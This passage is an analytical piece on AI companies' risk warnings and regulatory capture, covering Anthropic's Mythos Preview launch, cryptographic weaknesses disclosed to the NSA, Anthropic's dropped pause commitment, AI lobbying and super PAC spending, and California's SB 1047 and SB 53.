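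Fear can also produce rules that suit the company. Dickinson describes a recurring cycle, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The resulting rules tend to favour large companies. For example, if a hypothetical safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might welcome the law even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

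Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety practices such as evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. On their account, a company that warns of a danger also presents its own solution, which makes a binding rule seem unnecessary. Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety rules run a high risk of capture. Companies would ask for rules under Metcalf's criticism and try to prevent them under Yew and Judge's, but a company could do both by asking for light rules to prevent heavy ones.

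In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Anthropic replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. It also pointed out that California's SB 53, which it had supported, exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

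This is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 keeps start-ups out, but a weaker answer to the wider suspicion, because Anthropic had already published a safety framework and so had less to change than a large rival without one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also points out that today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed technical threshold eventually covers smaller firms than intended, which may be unable to comply. He would regulate companies instead of models, through private bodies that developers could choose to join in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A developer that endorsed such a scheme would be accepting oversight but also gaining legal protection.

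One reason to take the warnings at face value is that issuing them can hurt the company. A developer that announces a hazard may lose sales while it restricts the model. It also gives evidence to anyone who later sues, because it can no longer claim that it did not know about the hazard. The announcement invites regulators to ask what else the developer has found, and in Ding's model of warnings and rivals, it may also speed up competitors.

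One argument is that a company's warning gets heard because of its commercial success. A company that has built a frontier model can show people the software flaws it finds, whereas a researcher without one can only predict that some future system will find them on a large scale. The company also has business relationships with the firms that need to fix the flaws, and officials have a reason to take its calls. A more cautious developer that never reached the frontier would have had less to report and fewer people listening. Companies that want to grow have an interest in making this argument, but it is not obviously wrong.

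### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave different groups different amounts of information. The public learned that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, and saw a summary of its test scores. Maintainers of the affected software privately received the details of unpatched flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that selected organisations got access to the model itself through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and about 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

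Two weeks later, in an interview with the journalist Ashlee Vance, Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to building a bomb, threatening to drop it and then saying "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group.

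The comparison does not fairly reflect how much money Anthropic gave up. The $100 million was the value of the free use that Anthropic promised participants. The company also set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it had to pay only for the computing. It gave up more by forgoing the revenue from selling its best model to everyone, an amount outsiders cannot easily estimate. That loss was smaller than it seemed if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve such an expensive model widely.

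Altman may also have conceded more than he intended, because the bomb in his comparison is real. Someone who builds a bomb and sells shelters behaves badly, but people nearby would still be wise to take shelter.

Later events supported the factual part of the warning. By June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The count is Anthropic's, and partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft also gain if its models look impressive, because they sell access to them through their cloud services. But Google is also a competitor, and all the partners had security staff who would have noticed if the flaws were trivial or imaginary.

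OpenAI's conduct is better evidence, because the company had a strong reason to show that Anthropic was exaggerating. Soon after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme, running since February, that gave selected users access to its cybersecurity tools. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August it joined Anthropic and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. On September 1 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. It said that only trusted testers would get the strongest functions at first, although Altman had told Vance that OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases.

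OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and had to look impressive to investors and safe to governments. A cynic could say that OpenAI had simply learned how well the marketing worked, but would still have to explain the 10,000 flaws.

In public, the US government responded mostly with cooperation and advice. Anthropic consulted the government before expanding Project Glasswing. In June, a group of intelligence agencies told boards and executives to prepare for attacks by frontier AI and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies did not name any company. The government apparently did more in private. *The NSA's secret scramble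 to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The second case began in private. Three sets of findings about AI and cryptography became public in 2026, and much of the alarm in December came from people confusing them.

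| Finding | What became public | Systems affected | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and a simplified version of AES | Anthropic published them on July 28 | None in everyday use | Anyone, for HAWK; experts, for AES |
| Attack on lattice-based schemes | Anthropic published it on November 30 | Two algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, in theory | Cryptographers |
| Weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government revealed only their existence, on December 2 | Some cryptography in use today | Officials and some companies |

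Anthropic published the first two findings itself. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the model that produced the results and called them substantial research advances. The paper was a good advertisement and endangered nobody. The third finding might have been a better advertisement, but it affected systems that people rely on, and for months neither Anthropic nor OpenAI advertised with it.

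VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google started conversations in the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with developers on testing. The companies told them they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

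On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices revealed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance instructed these operators to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that websites widely use. Eight technology companies endorsed the change within a day.

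The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had gone further. Weeks earlier it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The accounts may be compatible, since an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow line of research without considering it a slowing of AI.

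If the reports are right, officials understood the warning, told the public to act and tried to restrain the senders within about half a year, which is one of the fastest known responses to an AI risk warning. The receiving agency's many cryptographers helped. An official at an ordinary regulator might have taken longer to see why the mathematics mattered.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had "promptly reported" them, and had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They did not mention a request to pause. They also declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. There are good reasons to withhold the methods, but withholding the dates is harder to justify, although publishing them might show a rival how quickly each company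 is progressing. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. In the Medicare case, dates showed how long OpenAI had waited.

By reporting in private, the companies gave up some freedom over timing and some months of publicity. They promised to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on common cryptography, which may annoy legitimate customers. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This last promise is the most informative, because a company that had invented or inflated the danger could have recommended an expensive upgrade to everyone else without rushing through its own.

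Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, according to a photograph caption in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026). By then the private talks had been going on for months. A company that treated every danger as an advertisement would have been tempted to mention this one before the sale. But silence also had some commercial advantages, because a reported government request to stop a line of research might worry investors.

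*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the disclosure as confusing and says its lack of detail led people online to speculate that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Some information still became public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet security company, confirmed that someone had briefed the company, and told people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. This gave anyone hoping to rediscover the weaknesses a better idea of where to look.

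The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, argued against slowing this research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in disclosing discoveries, because defenders need time, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attacks. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to find the same flaws first. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

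Goldwasser's argument works best for research that many people could do. If only two or three companies have models strong enough to find these weaknesses, a pause of several months might give defenders time to upgrade before anyone else caught up. A pause would also reduce the risk of theft, since a spy cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. And because the companies kept their results to themselves, their work was not quite the open scrutiny that she credits for the strength of modern cryptography. But a pause helps only if the companies really are ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third developer might soon do so too.

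### The promise Anthropic dropped

In their statement, the two companies cited Goldwasser and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Anthropic had used similar reasoning about a broader question in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. That month it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

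This could be true, and Askell and colleagues described the same race. But an unconditional promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when keeping it was expensive. Dropping it also weakened Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, which covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because an employee who thought the company ought to pause could no longer cite that promise.

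On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the statement, which accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, disagreed about a great deal. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

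Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This answer doesn't show whether the company is sincere, because a cynical company could give the same answer and build the same models. The critics' charge of hypocrisy is also inconclusive, because people who sincerely warn of a danger may still race towards it if they believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

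### What would separate the two readings

The risk a company takes in issuing a warning is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be risking more. The amount spent is a poor guide, because companies spend large sums on advertising and a $100 million gift of credits could be part of a campaign. Giving Mythos Preview to dozens of organisations with expert security teams did carry this kind of risk. If the model had been ordinary, they would have found out within weeks and Anthropic would have looked foolish. The 2023 statement about extinction carried no comparable risk, because no test could soon have proved its signers wrong.

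Letting outsiders check a warning is therefore often worth more than paying for it, but some claims are easier to check than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the attack on a weakened version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so Anthropic could release the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers the secret keys. The improved attack on AES is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the right thing. The public cannot check the secret weaknesses of December, but US officials assessed them and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed problem existed.

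The evidence is mixed on a third test, whether the company supports rules that would bind it. Anthropic eventually backed SB 1047, supported SB 53 and signed the European code of practice. None of these would stop either company from training its next model, and both were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. Lobbying and political donations may be better evidence of which rules a company wants than its public endorsements.

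The episodes of 2026 suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are willing to lose money over a warning but much less willing to fall behind a rival. In April, Anthropic gave up sales of its best model but kept the model for its own use. In December it accepted secrecy, new safeguards and an early upgrade of its systems, but argued against slowing the research. In February it dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind its competitors. OpenAI took the same position as Anthropic in December, and when it endorsed its employees' call for pacing in July, it described the need for pacing as a future one.

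The companies' behavior does not fit either reading very well. A company interested only in marketing would not have kept the cryptographic findings quiet for months, and one that put its warnings above everything else would probably have kept some version of the promise to pause or asked the government to impose a pause on everyone. The pattern would weaken if the companies turned out to have stopped their cryptography research when the NSA reportedly asked, because they would then have given up research as well as revenue.

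### Why a self-interested warning can still be true

When an official receives a warning, the company's motive matters less than how often it would give the same warning about a harmless model. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a company seeking publicity warns about all 20 and also about 40 of the 80 harmless ones. An official who knows this should still take each warning somewhat seriously, because 20 of the 60 warnings are true, which raises the chance that a given model is dangerous from 20% to 33%.

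Now suppose that outsiders can test the models, so false warnings embarrass the company and it gives only five of them. Then 20 of its 25 warnings, or 80%, are true. Its warnings are much more reliable, though the company is as greedy as before. If it warned about all 100 models, its warnings would be useless, but 20% of the models would still be dangerous. An official who dismissed the warnings as marketing and concluded that the models were safe would underestimate the danger.

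Anthropic and OpenAI had a commercial interest in telling the public that the cryptographic weaknesses were no immediate threat, just as Anthropic had an interest in saying that Mythos Preview was formidable. Readers who discounted the April warning because of who gave it have the same reason to discount the December reassurance, and to look at whether anyone without shares in the company has checked it. In December the US and British governments also judged that the weaknesses were no immediate threat, although the US agencies did so in consultation with the companies.

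## Lobbying, election spending and expert evidence

The government official who opens Pellman's two-page note has already heard a lot about AI. A lobbyist has told the official that new rules would help China. A trade association has sent a long submission, and a senator who asks about the office's plans won the last election with help from AI investors. All three can affect what happens to the note without knowing it exists, because they influence how serious the official thinks a danger is and how expensive a remedy would be. Some AI companies also lobby for stricter rules, which may help the warning.

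### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of how industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewees looked at a list of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most.

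| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
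| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and personal contacts | 7 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting came first partly because it takes many forms. Companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China. They also publish their own safety frameworks, which officials may then treat as the starting point for a law. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone in Congress. Pellman could do the same by turning the question of whether to launch its model into one about how the engineer configured the replica network.

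Information management has a more direct effect on warnings. One interviewee said that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another mentioned slow or unforthcoming answers to official inquiries. OpenAI's August 2026 reply to a lawmaker would fit that description, since it left out two employees' reported complaints about monitoring.

Information overload, the tactic Wagner described in 2010, came up in only one interview. Developers may have little need to overwhelm officials with documents if they can withhold the important ones.

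Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence industry already had. They were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of the rules against new competitors that Stigler had in mind. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry made little sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Two years later, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic, calling the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

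Testimony like this is useful because so much lobbying happens in private, but the counts record how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much it changes policy. The sample is too small and hand-picked to establish that academic capture, with ten mentions, matters more than media capture, with seven. Five of the interviews were with academics and researchers, who would notice research funding more readily than a private dinner. Wei and colleagues also deliberately left out influence that might benefit the public.

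That last omission matters because companies can use the same channels to deliver warnings. An executive who relies on meetings and reputation to argue against a rule can also use them to get a quick hearing about a dangerous model. Officials took the cryptographic findings of 2026 seriously partly because they already knew and respected the companies that reported them.

### Who pays for research

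An official who doubts Pellman's account might ask a university for a second opinion. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, and was 9% in 2022. As the title indicates, papers funded by large technology companies receive more citations.

Nine per cent is less than talk of academic capture might suggest, but the figures stop in 2022, before most of the recent growth in spending on AI. Money is also only one form of support. A researcher who needs a company's computers or its unreleased model depends on that company even without receiving money from it.

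Funding declarations can also miss many of the ties between researchers and industry. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 20% of published articles revealed such ties, while public data showed disclosable ties for 49%. Research connected to industry also had about twice the impact of independent work. Disclosure may be better or worse in AI research.

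A tie to industry does not make a finding false, and a company can influence what officials read without changing any researcher's mind. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that companies can support people who already agree with them. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year about a danger, which five of them think is serious and five do not. If a company pays for assistants who let the five sceptics write two papers each, an official will find twice as many sceptical papers as worried ones, although all ten researchers believe what they did before.

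Tobacco companies used this method to amplify sceptical scientists. An AI company could use it to amplify worried researchers, and several developers do fund research on the dangers of AI. In both cases, an official would be wrong to treat the number of papers as a measure of how many experts agree.

### Comments on proposed rules

Public comments are better documented than lobbying at dinners. Before a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider the comments people submit. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published an analysis of 2,664 such comments on AI that examined who supplied evidence and what kind.

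Tran and colleagues searched the US government's official journal for AI-related dockets, the files in which an agency collects comments on a subject. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, which made up most of the total, along with mass mailings and files without readable text.

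A language model then extracted the sources cited in each remaining comment, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites. They compared types of commenter using a statistical model that adjusted for comment length, docket and repeated comments from the same organisation.

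The adjustment for length is important because longer comments contain more citations. Without it, a wealthy company could appear well informed just because it paid for a 40-page comment. The last column in this table applies Tran and colleagues' estimated ratios to their figure of about four citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Citations at typical length |
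|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

In comments of equal length, businesses cited less than half as many sources as universities, government bodies or civil society organisations. According to the same model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business would have to write roughly twice as much as a university to cite as many sources. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses cited mostly websites.

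Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but did not find this. Thirty-eight commenters (5%) made 55% of all self-citations. Civil society organisations were the largest group of these, with 13, followed by businesses with 10 and universities with 9.

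This is mildly encouraging for outside researchers with a warning, because officials who read the comments will find plenty of evidence that did not come from a company. But citation counts are a crude measure of what a developer knows. If Pellman described its own unpublished test in detail, that would not count as a citation, but a link to a newspaper article would. The business category also includes companies that only use AI, so the averages may not describe frontier developers.

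How companies and their trade associations divide the work may matter more than the averages. Trade associations cited legal texts more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. A company can therefore submit a short, friendly comment under its own name while an association makes the detailed legal argument against the rule.

Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any of this evidence changed a decision, partly because many of the dockets never led to a regulation. They cite Love's earlier study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment mainly to show a court that someone read it. The method also misses private meetings. If Pellman's chief executive persuades an official over lunch to drop a testing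 requirement, the proposal may never appear in a docket.

### Lobbying in 2026

US law requires lobbyists to report their clients, their fees and the subjects they raised. *Generative Influence*, an analysis for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025 (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). This was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

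Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairs, and universities, unions, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the remaining 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists working on AI (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

These numbers make the AI lobby look more united than it is. Tanglis and O'Grady included lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and they counted a lobbyist who spent the year on taxes and mentioned AI once as a full AI lobbyist. Software and services companies employed only 30% of the lobbyists working for corporations. A hospital chain that lobbies on AI might want developers to carry more of the liability for mistakes, which developers would oppose.

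Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Issue One (2026), a political reform group, found that 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. That total covers everything they lobbied about, including social media, and neither figure isolates lobbying on AI risk.

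| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | January to March | $7.1 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million |

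Meta's figures come from Fortune (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The half-year figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. According to the summary, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. The combined figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, which found that the three companies spent 61% more than in the same months of 2025.

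Anthropic, the developer best known for its warnings, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI did. In the second quarter, it lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This is equally consistent with wanting officials to act on its warnings and with wanting to write the rules. The disclosures don't show which motive applies because they list subjects but not arguments. "AI safety standards" could mean that a lobbyist asked for stricter standards, weaker ones or a delay.

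European officials also hear mostly from companies. In 2023, when the European Union negotiated most of the AI Act, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members were with the AI industry, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited by Wei and colleagues. The Act still passed, though Wei and colleagues' European interviewees said the industry had tried to narrow which models it covered.

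### Leading the Future and Public First

Companies and their investors also try to influence who gets elected. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy before the November 2026 elections, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
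|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through a related non-profit |
| Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

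AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a figure of over $180 million. The figures differ mostly because the centre, which favours tighter campaign-finance rules, counted what companies and individuals had given, including to non-profits that do not reveal their donors, while White counted what the super PACs had spent on seats in Congress. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left after the election, and Anthropic had stipulated that its gift to Public First's non-profit could not go towards elections.

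More than a quarter of the $79 million was spent on one congressional primary, in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, while Public First tried to elect him. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Published totals for spending on the Bores race differ. Stan's two figures add up to about $23.1 million, while Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, uses federal election records to put the two networks' total at $21.3 million. The gap of about 8% could come from rounding, late filings or different decisions about which committees belong to a network. If Leading the Future's $8.1 million is right, Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First, so on either account Public First outspent its opponent by at least 60% and still lost.

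The winner also wanted AI safety rules, so the result was not a clear victory for the companies that oppose regulation. They may have cared more about deterring other legislators. Both Sledge and Campaign Legal Center trace the strategy to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built up a large fund to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward those who did not. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it might attract $8 million in hostile advertising. If the legislator quietly drops the idea, nobody will record it as an effect of the Bores race. Public First's spending may have weakened this threat, because the legislator can also hope for $15 million in support.

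The networks were more cautious afterwards. Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on a candidate who will win anyway cannot change the result, but it might make the new member of Congress more willing to take a meeting.

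In the competitive race where it spent the most, two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. These results are poor evidence about AI, because voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans that year. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

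### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most powerful AI models from contributing to disasters such as biological attacks. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both worked at OpenAI, also supported the bill and complained to the governor that the company had called for regulation but then opposed an actual bill.

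OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle the subject. Some opponents had less to gain. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, feared that it would harm academic and open-source research, and several Democratic members of Congress from California also objected.

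In a public letter, Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, criticising its plan for a new state agency and the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators then dropped the agency and limited that power, and Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is better evidence of influence than any spending total, because outsiders can compare the letter with the bill's text before and after. The changes were not necessarily bad, since lawmakers are supposed to amend bills when someone points out a problem.

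Both houses passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Their 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

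| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, with a longer deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but narrower |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | No |
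| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million |

For a model that used $100 million worth of computing, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. California mostly kept the provisions that give officials information and dropped those that would have required developers to act on a danger, undergo an annual outside audit or pay heavy fines for failing. It therefore became easier for a warning to reach an official, but the official gained little new power to act on it.

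The opposition also changed. No AI company openly fought SB 53, although OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. The congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A developer that belongs to one can stay neutral, or even sound supportive, while its membership fees help pay for the opposition.

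The companies got a law they could accept, but that outcome does not establish that they caused the veto. Newsom may have believed his own objections, which some independent researchers shared. He may also have worried about jobs in California without being lobbied.

### Why spending does not prove influence

Companies spend most on lobbying when they feel threatened, so spending totals can mislead about its effect. Suppose a company spends $1 million in years when no AI bill is under discussion and $5 million in years when one is. Without lobbying, a bill would have a 40% chance of passing, and the company's lobbying cuts this to 20%. Someone who looked only at the records would see that no bills passed in the low-spending years and one in five passed in the high-spending years. Lobbying would seem to encourage regulation, although it had stopped half the bills that would otherwise have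 passed.

The real figures may show the same pattern. POGO found that lobbying rose sharply in the summer of 2026, when AI companies faced criticism from both parties and a growing chance of regulation. By early December Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Tanglis and O'Grady say that the surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation". That is possible, but Congress leaves many subjects unregulated for years even when there is much less lobbying.

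Influence can also cost almost nothing. The White House consulted AI companies about the commitments they signed in September 2026, and an executive who can phone a cabinet member has less need of a lobbying firm. Heavy spending can also fail, as when Public First spent about $15 million on a candidate who lost. The most useful records for tracing a warning would be officials' diaries and the documents that companies hand over in meetings. A researcher could then check whether an official who received a warning met the company's lobbyists before deciding what to do, and whether the decision followed the lobbyists' wording.

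### The case for one national rulebook

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies want a single national framework because, they argue, 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. They have a reasonable case. A developer will face different deadlines for reporting incidents in New York and California, even for the same model. A company the size of Google can employ lawyers to follow every state's rules, but a start-up may not be able to.

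National agencies are also better equipped to interpret some warnings. A state emergency office that received the cryptographic findings of 2026 would have had to ask an agency like the NSA to explain them.

Some critics of AI regulation oppose AI-specific rules altogether. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather enough information to write good rules for a technology that changes this fast, and that agencies struggle to update the rules once they exist. He would rely on older general laws about fraud, contracts and harm. His argument applies to every level of government, so it gives little support to a national rulebook. General laws would also do little to help an official who has received a warning, since courts usually act after someone has been harmed.

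Ball doubts that technology companies are the main threat to a central regulator. He points out that they have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all press for rules that protect their own work from AI. If he is right, all these groups would have a strong incentive to lobby a single national regulator. Separate state rules are untidy, but a group that wants to weaken them has to persuade more than one state.

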